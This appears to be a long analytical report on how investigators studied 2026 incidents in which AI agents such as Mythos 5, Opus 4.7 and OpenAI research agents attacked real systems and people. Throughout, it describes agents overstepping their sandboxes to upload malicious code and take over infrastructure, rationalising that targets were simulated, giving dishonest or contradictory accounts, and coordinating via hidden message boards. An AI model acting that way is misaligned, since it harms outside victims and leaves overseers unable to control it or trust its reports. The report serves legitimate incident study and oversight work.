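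The readers need to agree on a definition of what they are counting before they start. METR's two estimates of the share of agents interested in transcript tampering were about 50 per cent and at least 20 per cent. In a set of 1,300 agents, that is about 650 compared with at least 260. Much of the gap comes from the looser criteria behind the higher figure, but METR also thinks its final classifier applied the question too narrowly, making the lower figure too low.

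Having people read a sample of the transcripts would show roughly how far off the classifier's count is. Suppose the classifier flags 260 of 1,300 transcripts, and people read 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,040. They agree with 95 of the flags and find ten cases of tampering interest among the unflagged transcripts. The 260 flagged transcripts then contain about 247 true cases, and the rest contain about 104. The corrected total is 351, or 27 per cent, and the classifier's recall is 247 out of 351, or 70 per cent. The estimate is rough, because finding ten cases in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 5 to 18 per cent, which puts the corrected total between about 23 and 33 per cent. That range is still more informative than "at least 20 per cent". The reading would take two people about a week at ten minutes a transcript, or less if they read only selected passages.

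Corrections like this also matter when investigators compare two rates. Anthropic prefers to compare conditions judged by the same grader, which protects the direction of a difference better than its size. If a grader catches 60 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, true rates of 20 and 40 per cent will appear as 20 and 30 per cent. The first rate is correct only by coincidence, and the measured difference is half the true one.

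Small samples work well for common behaviour. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinator. That sample is enough to show that the coordinator reached a substantial share of the agents, probably between 15 and 49 per cent.

Rare behaviour is a different matter. If a share p of the transcripts contain a missed case, the chance that n random transcripts contain none is

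(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the largest share of misses that is still reasonably compatible with finding none, about 3 / n. Reading 3,000 transcripts without finding a miss therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the share is below about 0.1 per cent. Across the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, that could still mean up to about 9,200 misses.

| Transcripts read, with no misses found | Missed cases there could still be among 9.2 million | Reading time at ten minutes each |
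|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 92,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 9,200 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 920 | 2.5 working years |
| 300,000 | 90 | 25 working years |
| 2.4 million | 10 | 200 working years |

The last row is based on the number of transcripts people would have to read to be 95 per cent sure of catching at least one of ten hidden cases. If they read a share f of the collection, the chance of missing all ten is (1 − f)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when f is about 26 per cent, or 2.4 million transcripts. To be equally sure of catching a single hidden case, they would have to read 95 per cent of the collection. The table's figures hold only if readers recognise every case they come across. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the number of cases that could remain after 3,000 readings rises to about 11,500.

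Investigators are more likely to find missed cases if they concentrate on transcripts that the model rated slightly suspicious but cleared. Suppose they read 2,000 of the 100,000 most suspicious cleared transcripts and find nothing. That group could still contain up to about 150 missed cases, which is a much more useful limit. But if they can read only 1,000 of the other 9.1 million transcripts and find nothing, up to about 27,000 missed cases could remain there. The approach works if the missed cases tend to rank high in suspicion. An incident could be anywhere in the ranking if the model did not understand it or if the suspect agent persuaded the model that nothing was wrong.

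A sample of this size cannot support the claim that there were no other incidents. That claim requires evidence that the search has high recall for the relevant kind of case, and getting that evidence from planted cases takes much less work than getting it from sampling.

### Estimating the total from two searches

A second model can find cases that the first one missed, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. If n₁ is the number in the first catch, n₂ the number in the second and m the number caught both times, the estimated total is

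N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one investigator finds 40 harmful transcripts and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The first investigator found 24 of the second one's 30 transcripts, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all the harmful transcripts, the total is 40 / 0.8, or 50. Together the two have found 46 different transcripts, so about four should still be undiscovered.

The calculation depends on the two searches being independent, meaning that a case found by one investigator is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose there are another 50 cases that neither investigator can recognise, perhaps because both accept the same false excuse. The true total is now 100, but the investigators still find 40 and 30 cases with 24 in common, so the formula still gives 50. They believe they have found 92 per cent of the cases when they have found 46 per cent. The usual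 margin of error, from about 46 to 55, does not include the true total either.

This can happen even when each investigator has some chance of finding every case. Suppose that of 100 cases, 50 are easy and 50 are hard, and that each investigator finds 70 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each finds 40 cases, and on average they have 25 in common, so the formula gives a total of 64 instead of 100.

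| Situation | First search | Second search | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent searches | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| Fifty more cases that neither can see | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 100 |
| Half the cases easy, half hard | 40 | 40 | 25 | 64 | 100 |
| The same model run twice | 40 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 100 |

The last row shows the main statistical problem with using closely related investigators. Two runs of one model will agree on nearly everything, so the estimated number of missed findings will be close to zero. A search appears more complete when the two investigators share more blind spots. If two investigators look for different things, they will have few finds in common and the estimate will be too high.

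Planted cases can reveal the bias. Suppose investigators plant 40 cases, and the two models find 28 and 26 of them, with 24 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 30 cases instead of 40. The investigators should expect it to underestimate the number of real cases too, at least those that resemble the planted ones.

A model from another developer is a better choice for the second search than the model that did the first. The second list of cases can also come from network records or a victim's own list of affected machines. These sources have gaps too, but the gaps in a network log don't depend on how persuasively the agent justified its connections.

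A second model also helps reduce false alarms. Anand and colleagues found that 350 false alarms came from only one or two of their five models, and 19 came from four or more. Requiring two models to agree before an item goes to a person would therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also lose every true case that only one model recognised. The researchers did not measure how far the models' misses overlapped, partly because a miss leaves no output to study. Capture-recapture estimates of how many cases all the models missed depend on that overlap, so investigators would have to measure it themselves.

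In 18 of the 19 false alarms shared by several models, the models relied heavily on alarming names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". A model this sensitive to names might also be too easily reassured by harmless-sounding ones, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave their malicious changes titles such as "standalone metadata test".

### Settling disagreements

When two models disagree, a person should decide, working from the original log entries. They can read the models' written explanations after forming a view, since a fluent explanation may persuade a person as easily as it persuades another model. Hiding which model gave which verdict also helps, because then nobody can side with a model just because it has the better reputation.

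METR came across a disagreement of this kind while looking for agents that tried to avoid detection by people. One agent had considered loading its code a different way because that would be "less suspicious". METR included this among its examples, but one of its analysis agents argued that the remark was about an automated service that rejected malicious-looking web addresses. METR published the objection in a footnote. A person would settle the question by reading the entries just before the remark. If the service had just rejected the agent's code, the analysis agent was probably right.

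People also disagree. Two of the researchers in Anand and colleagues' study independently rated 30 of the models' explanations from 1 to 5. Their ratings were within one point of each other 93 per cent of the time, but they scored only 0.41 on a stricter measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model judge scored 0.58 against the researchers' agreed ratings. If two people often reach different verdicts on the same entries, the definition probably needs rewriting, and earlier verdicts that relied on it need rechecking.

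Reviewing disagreements by hand is slow but manageable. If two models assess 10,000 findings and disagree on 8 per cent, one person spending ten minutes on each disagreement would need about 133 hours. Investigators should also review a random sample of the findings on which the models agreed, because both models may have made the same guess. When Yun and colleagues withheld the table of labels, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported answer in 11 cases. All 11 answers matched the full records, so comparing the models' answers with each other or with the records would not have shown that they were guesses.

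## Establishing why the agents acted

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, it said that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of a simulation, because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

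In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It still thinks that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blames two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when doing so could cause harm. The July explanation had relied on the models' chains of thought, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic later regretted this reliance.

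If Mythos 5 attacked because it sincerely believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. If the belief was mostly an excuse for finishing the task, the same evidence should have changed its statements more than its actions. Anthropic used four methods to find out which explanation was right: reading the chain of thought, asking follow-up questions, rerunning the model with edited evidence, and examining its internal activity.

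### Reading the chain of thought

Some of Mythos 5's reasoning suggests that it did not much care whether the internet was real. In five places, it responded to evidence that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. These remarks are weak evidence, because Anthropic found none of them at a point where the model was considering a harmful action.

The omissions in the agents' reasoning are more telling. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while it was trying payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. By contrast, the internal research model used about 50,000 tokens on that question, though it reached the wrong answer. The early version of Opus 4.6 described its targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, but none of them considered whether it had permission to attack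 those targets. These gaps show that a model did not work through a question in writing before it acted. They can't prove that it never considered the question, because models do not write down everything that influences them.

Investigators also need to know which model wrote the reasoning they are reading. Some services provide only a summary written by a second model. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran AISI's incident with summarised reasoning, they found a refusal to continue in the summaries of 15 to 45 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model. The original incident transcript also contained one. The researchers think the summarising model introduced these refusals. An investigator who attributed them to Mythos 5 might report that it had second thoughts during the attack.

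### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators ask a follow-up question by cutting the transcript off at a chosen point, adding a message from a human, and collecting many answers. The model that answers has the agent's whole history up to that point as input, but its reply is newly generated and is not a memory of what the agent was thinking.

Small changes to the wording of a question can greatly affect a model's answers. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27 per cent of its answers, up from 13 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. That may be right, but promising privacy also gives the model a hint that the questioner expects an admission. Asking the same question in a test that really was simulated would show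 how many of the extra admissions came from the hint.

Mythos 5 also gave contradictory answers. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it retracted the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when the researchers challenged it. It had received no new evidence, so at least one of the two answers was not an honest report of what it believed.

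Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the opposite direction. It first said in 75 per cent of its answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. The researchers then asked who had granted this authorisation, whether it covered a real company's production system, and what the model should do if it could not name a grant. Opus 4.7 then conceded every time that it had no permission. These were leading questions, so the concessions are weak evidence of what it had thought during the attack. Its first answers are better evidence, though they too depend on the model knowing its own reasons.

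It would help if investigators wrote their questions before seeing any answers, asked each in several wordings, and published all the results. Otherwise, they could easily get a single striking admission by rewording a question until one appears.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling lets investigators test why an agent acted without relying on the model's own explanation. They return to a point in the transcript, change something the model has just seen, and run the model from there many times, with and without the change. They then count how often it takes the harmful action. A reliable difference between the two sets of runs must come from the change.

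Anthropic did this at action 58 of the Mythos 5 transcript, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the malicious package. The researchers added either signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, or signs that it was fake, then let the model take five turns.

At action 67, signs of realism raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. At action 58, it acted outside its sandbox in between 74 and 89 per cent of runs, whichever evidence it saw. The second explanation predicts this pattern, which is the best reason to doubt the July account.

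The July account was partly right, however. In a further test, the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So it did respond to the difference between real and simulated targets, but only when there was no room for doubt, and it seems to have treated any remaining uncertainty as permission.

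Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of cue, evidence that it lacked permission. More proof that the target was a real company made no difference, because the model's reasoning already described it as one.

| Model | What the researchers added | Runs with action against real systems |
|---|---|---:|
| Mythos 5, action 67 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, action 67 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
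| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 reruns in each condition, which would mean the count fell from 33 runs to 11 with the banner. Most of the 11 only read pages or data. One run still tried something more aggressive, compared with ten without the banner.

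Mythos 5 sometimes responded to limits on its permission too, so it does not contrast cleanly with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. Without a reminder it never stopped. The rate fell to 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and to 40 per cent with three turns. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. An investigator who tests an edit at only one distance from the harmful action could therefore conclude either that the model obeys instructions or that it mostly ignores them, depending on the distance chosen.

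### The model that stopped

Resampling made the internal research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. Anthropic reran the model from the action at which it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions per run, and it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the runs. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name and other details with obviously fictitious ones, so evidence that the company was real did affect the model's behaviour, but did not reliably make it stop.

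Anthropic does not know whether the model would have stopped a little later. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would still be attacking would be 57 per cent (0.945¹⁰) after 100 actions and 10 per cent after 400. But if whatever kept it going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, it might have continued indefinitely.

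The researchers also wrote the first words of the model's next reasoning themselves, a technique called prefilling. The model backed off every time the prefill asserted that the situation was real, and carried on every time it asserted that the situation was simulated. A neutral prefill produced a rate of 14 per cent, well above the original 5.5, so interrupting the model's reasoning may have an effect whatever the words are. Any experiment with prefills therefore needs a neutral version.

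Another change to the instructions showed that lacking a way to quit was one cause of the model's actions, which asking about its beliefs would not have revealed. The researchers gave the model a command for ending the task, without penalty, if a fault in its environment made the task impossible. When they reran it from about the time its target machine had shut down, it gave up within four turns in every run. When they reran it from a later point, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of runs. The early Opus 4.6 had also broken its own target by accident, and it tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command did not work. Both models attacked strangers after their tasks had become impossible and they had no working way to quit. A laboratory can fix this cause quickly, though it does not excuse what the models did.

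Reruns usually start after the model has already done something wrong, so their results partly reflect its tendency to continue what it was doing. An inserted line may also look out of place, and a model that notices may behave differently from one in a real incident.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token and uses them to determine what to write next. Interpretability tools are designed to translate these numbers into something people can read. In principle, they could show that a model represents its target as real while writing that the target is fake.

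Anthropic used two such tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent. The template lens (T-lens) scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, such as "perhaps".

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens picked up words of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. The model had written no such words itself. The NLA gave some indication that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly called it simulated. For example, the NLA described a real Stripe checkout next to a passage about a simulated payment page.

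The effects are small, and NLA outputs sometimes contain made-up content. The 44 cases would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the NLA gives the same indication when a model is in a simulation that looks realistic. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

Signs of deliberate rationalisation are weaker still. NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation in 103 (4 per cent) of the 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing such a justification, so the tool may simply have described the text.

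The researchers examined 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would not touch a real target and then carried on anyway, and they found the signal in ten. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. That comparison is useful only if there were many such answers. If these were the 15 similar answers in which the model did not carry on, a signal present in 5 per cent of answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

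Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. That ranking is debatable when the question is why a model acted, because the July mistake came from trusting the chain of thought. Most of the evidence that corrected the mistake came from comparing the model's behaviour or judgement under different conditions.

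### Two studies of the AISI incident

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a study of Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub maintainer. AISI introduced its findings in the post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote the full report.

The researchers edited the run's compaction summary. It had called real people "personas", so they replaced this with neutral wording and then added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, or that an attack would have consequences for real people. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. An AI simulator without internet access supplied the results of the models' commands.

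Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of clarifications, so the true rate is probably at least 86 per cent. When the researchers asked it directly about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack reduced attacks to three in 25 runs.

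Two details weaken the result slightly. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing for a harmful action as continuing, so not every run counted this way reached the maintainer. The summary also still contained a ranked list of next steps in which Mythos 5 had planned the attack, so the clarifications had to override an existing plan. This is realistic, because a model in a long run does inherit its earlier plans, but it means the experiment partly tests whether the model keeps following a plan it has already made.

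Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that contradicted their answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

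AISI calls Mythos 5's behaviour motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Its evidence includes 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Some were circular. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. It also treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a well-made simulation, although sources on the real internet would be expected to agree too. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than the less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The arguments always supported continuing the attack. The researchers report finding no bad arguments that the maintainer was real, but knowing that the maintainer was real may have made such arguments harder for them to notice.

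The bias also grew during the attack. In the 25 runs that included every clarification, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. A model that reviewed only the tool calls and results judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 runs, was neutral in six, and suggested the maintainer was simulated in one.

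Anthropic studied all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of scope and examined the GitHub attack more closely. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. This is harsher than Anthropic's September judgement of the earlier incidents, which found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. The fake identities are a separate issue because they were meant to deceive someone else.

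*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that the two studies both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed mainly on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested.

AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

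The evidence that better training helped comes mostly from Anthropic's September work. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test. Anthropic's replication of the incidents found higher rates of harmful behaviour in the newer models than AISI's did. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two replications used different scenarios and definitions of harm, and neither is a reliable guide to how often these models would attack in real use. In both, Mythos 5 behaved harmfully much more often than its successors, and training and test awareness may each explain part of the difference.

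AISI describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams studied the same transcripts, worked closely together and discussed their findings throughout. Their agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between two groups that had not spoken.

### When one model is witness, simulator and grader

In many of these experiments, models from the Claude family answered questions about their own conduct, made up the tool outputs in longer reruns, and graded what each answer or action meant. In AISI's study, Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified every result, and it was also one of the models being tested.

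A model used as a witness may be unable to report its reasons accurately, or may conceal them. A model used as a simulator may write unconvincing output, which gives the model under investigation good reason to think the situation isn't real. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident because of similar doubts. Mythos 5 considered the possibility in only 9 per cent of its runs in the replicated incident, so this problem probably affected its results much less. A model used as a grader may misread an answer or accept an excuse from the model under investigation.

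| Result | Relies on the model's own account | Relies on simulated outputs | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues about permission reduced Opus 4.7's attacks | No | Only after the first turn, if at all | Well |
| Signs of realism did not change Mythos 5's actions | No | After the first turn | Fairly well |
| Mythos 5 attacked despite 16 clarifications | No | Throughout | Fairly well |
| Newer models attack less often | No | Throughout | The direction does; the cause is uncertain |
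| Admissions of harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent in private | Yes | No | Weakly |

Model graders probably contributed to the results in every row, but relying on them matters less where the result is an action. A person or a program can check whether a rerun contains a command to upload a package, whereas deciding whether a hedged answer "acknowledges harm" takes judgement. Grader error is also less likely to explain large differences than small ones. If there were no real effect, only a very inaccurate grader could produce a fall from 69 per cent to zero.

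Bias towards Claude models can't explain the main findings either, because graders and simulators from the Claude family produced results in which a Claude model did worst. Such a bias could most easily have affected the favourable figures, especially Opus 5's rate of 1 per cent, because Opus 5 was both the subject and the judge.

Laboratories could settle much of this by changing one role at a time. They could repeat a tenth of the runs with a simulator from another developer, and replace the grader with a simple program wherever the harmful action involves a recognisable command. Where they still need a model to grade, they should hide the edited evidence from it so it cannot tell which condition it is judging. If the results barely change, readers will have much less reason to worry about the three roles.

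### When nobody can run the suspect model

Three of the four methods require a working copy of the model. OpenAI locked away its research model's weights after the Hugging Face attack, so METR had only the chain of thought and other records of what the agents had done.

A related model is a poor substitute for the model under investigation. Anthropic placed nine Claude models at the same decision points in its incident transcripts and counted how often each held back on the next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, while the other eight ranged from roughly half the time to always. In the internal research model's transcript, Opus 4.6 held back about 85 per cent of the time and the much newer Opus 5 almost never did. An investigator who used one of these models to explain another's behaviour could have reached very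 different conclusions depending on which model they chose.

OpenAI could still rerun GPT-5.6 Sol from its own transcripts, which would help explain the behaviour of the roughly 5 per cent of agents that ran on it. OpenAI would not need to recreate the message board for a single-turn test, because the transcript already contains the messages the agent had read.

For the other 95 per cent, investigators can't run the most useful experiments until they have access to the weights. Many of those agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and Anthropic's internal model gave up on such a task when it had a way to do so. Investigators would like to know whether OpenAI's model would have done the same, and whether a clear rule against using the open internet would have kept it off Hugging Face. The transcripts show that the agents wrote about looking there for clues about the scorer, but not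 what would have stopped them.

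## Bringing in outside investigators and reporting the result

When OpenAI locked away its research model, METR lost the chance to question it too, though METR had no say in the decision. Outside investigators depend on what a laboratory lets them see. They can still improve an investigation a good deal, depending on the terms they agree to.

### What an outsider adds

In an internal investigation, the people judging the incident often work alongside those who trained the model, set up the test and missed the early warnings. They may own shares in the company, and they usually use the company's own models to read the records. An honest team could get every fact right and still lean towards the kinder explanation wherever the evidence is unclear, and few of their colleagues would have a reason to object.

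In 2026, outsiders helped partly by asking for files. OpenAI assembled its fuller set of transcripts because METR had complained about gaps, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while still gathering material for METR.

A second investigator can also show that a question is still open. AISI and Anthropic both studied the attack on the GitHub maintainer but, as XenoSpectrum noted, disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Someone who read only one of the studies might have thought the question was settled. Neither organization was involved in the other's mistake, either. Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI had run the test with internet access switched on, which Anthropic says was AISI's standard practice at the time but no longer is.

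Outside investigators add less when the laboratory supplies the records, the explanations and the model used to read the records. The storage area that held the OpenAI agents' message board contained about 20 million entries. METR worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", and examined the other 18.8 million only with an OpenAI researcher, partly through a random sample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had selected. They saw no deliberate messages among those entries, though more than 90 per cent seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. That finding is probably right, but a fault in OpenAI's data or in Sol's selection could have gone unnoticed.

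### Three investigators at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, and work began that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises and later invited them back for four more. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part in the attack, and were any of them only for testing?
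- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their key actions, in order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
- Did different agents collaborate, and how?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The day before, METR had published a post on how independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after an incident. A propensity is something a model tends to do across many situations. The post outlines the questions such an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share the results. The first six questions in the OpenAI agreement have close counterparts in the post.

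OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It is a fair one, and METR found that the impossible tasks in ExploitGym pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. It is also the only question whose answer could shift some responsibility away from OpenAI's models.

The agreement left out three topics from the July post: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be fixed. These topics deal most directly with the models' propensities, while the seven agreed questions are mostly about what the agents did in one week. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans.

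OpenAI set the dates as well. The period began on 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, and ended on 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This left out earlier events. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a protein database file that it could not reach and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden access.

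Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, but METR could not investigate this under the agreement. During the same period, OpenAI had trained the research agents that built the July message board, so the May records are probably some of the best evidence of how the behaviour arose.

Within the agreed period, access was fairly good. METR received raw chains of thought and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could ask for more data but could not look through OpenAI's systems itself. In line with its usual policy, METR took no payment, but it accepted the free computing credits, so OpenAI controlled how much the investigators could read.

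METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw snippets of chain of thought, and METR had to paraphrase all but thirty in the public report. Where OpenAI removed something, they tried to agree on wording that described the omission. METR states at the front of the public report that, apart from the redactions noted there, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

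OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR responded by making corrections and editing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Correcting errors is normal, but readers will find changes of emphasis harder to judge without seeing the earlier drafts.

OpenAI separately engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. CrowdStrike's work therefore covered some areas that METR's agreement excluded. Its job was to advise OpenAI, while METR and Redwood published a report under their own names.

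### Were the terms too narrow?

Critics in the AI safety community objected that three investigators were too few, and that the period under review left out 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they could not run experiments on it. Some critics refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI had chosen the scope, could cut the text and could decline to invite anyone next time, yet still got the credit for letting outsiders in.

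METR openly says it was accommodating because its work depends on good relations with AI companies and it wants to avoid discouraging them from volunteering information about misaligned agents. The investigators were aware that their conduct might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also saw value in getting involved early, while OpenAI was still investigating.

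METR deserves credit for the admission, but the pressure to be gentle was real. That pressure does not seem to have changed the main findings, since no company would choose to announce that about 700 of its agents had joined an attack. It is more likely to have affected the tone. The complaint about scope is harder to answer, because careful work on seven questions can't make up for the ones METR had agreed not to ask. OpenAI could have kept the short list for August and committed in writing to a second stage covering May, 19 July and the model's training.

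OpenAI has since given outsiders more time on other subjects. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

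### METR at Anthropic

As written, Anthropic's agreement with METR looks considerably better. It runs for eight weeks, the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. It will investigate all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely as the others.

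Anthropic announced the agreement in September, so if the eight weeks began then, they ended in November. There was still no sign of METR's report in early December. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates had no entry for it, but this is weak evidence that the report was unpublished, because the list also omitted the August report on Hugging Face. The investigation may be taking longer than eight weeks.

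METR has a second, broader arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

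METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

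Formal rights are a poor guide to how much a company will redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But they based their review on a single internal document, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Outsiders with wider access will probably face more redactions, which makes the right to disclose those redactions more important.

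Laboratories have security reasons for caution, besides embarrassment and competition. In August METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public AI models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an outside group that held complete transcripts of successful cyberattacks would be an attractive target. Having investigators work on the laboratory's premises reduces this risk but leaves the records under the laboratory's control.

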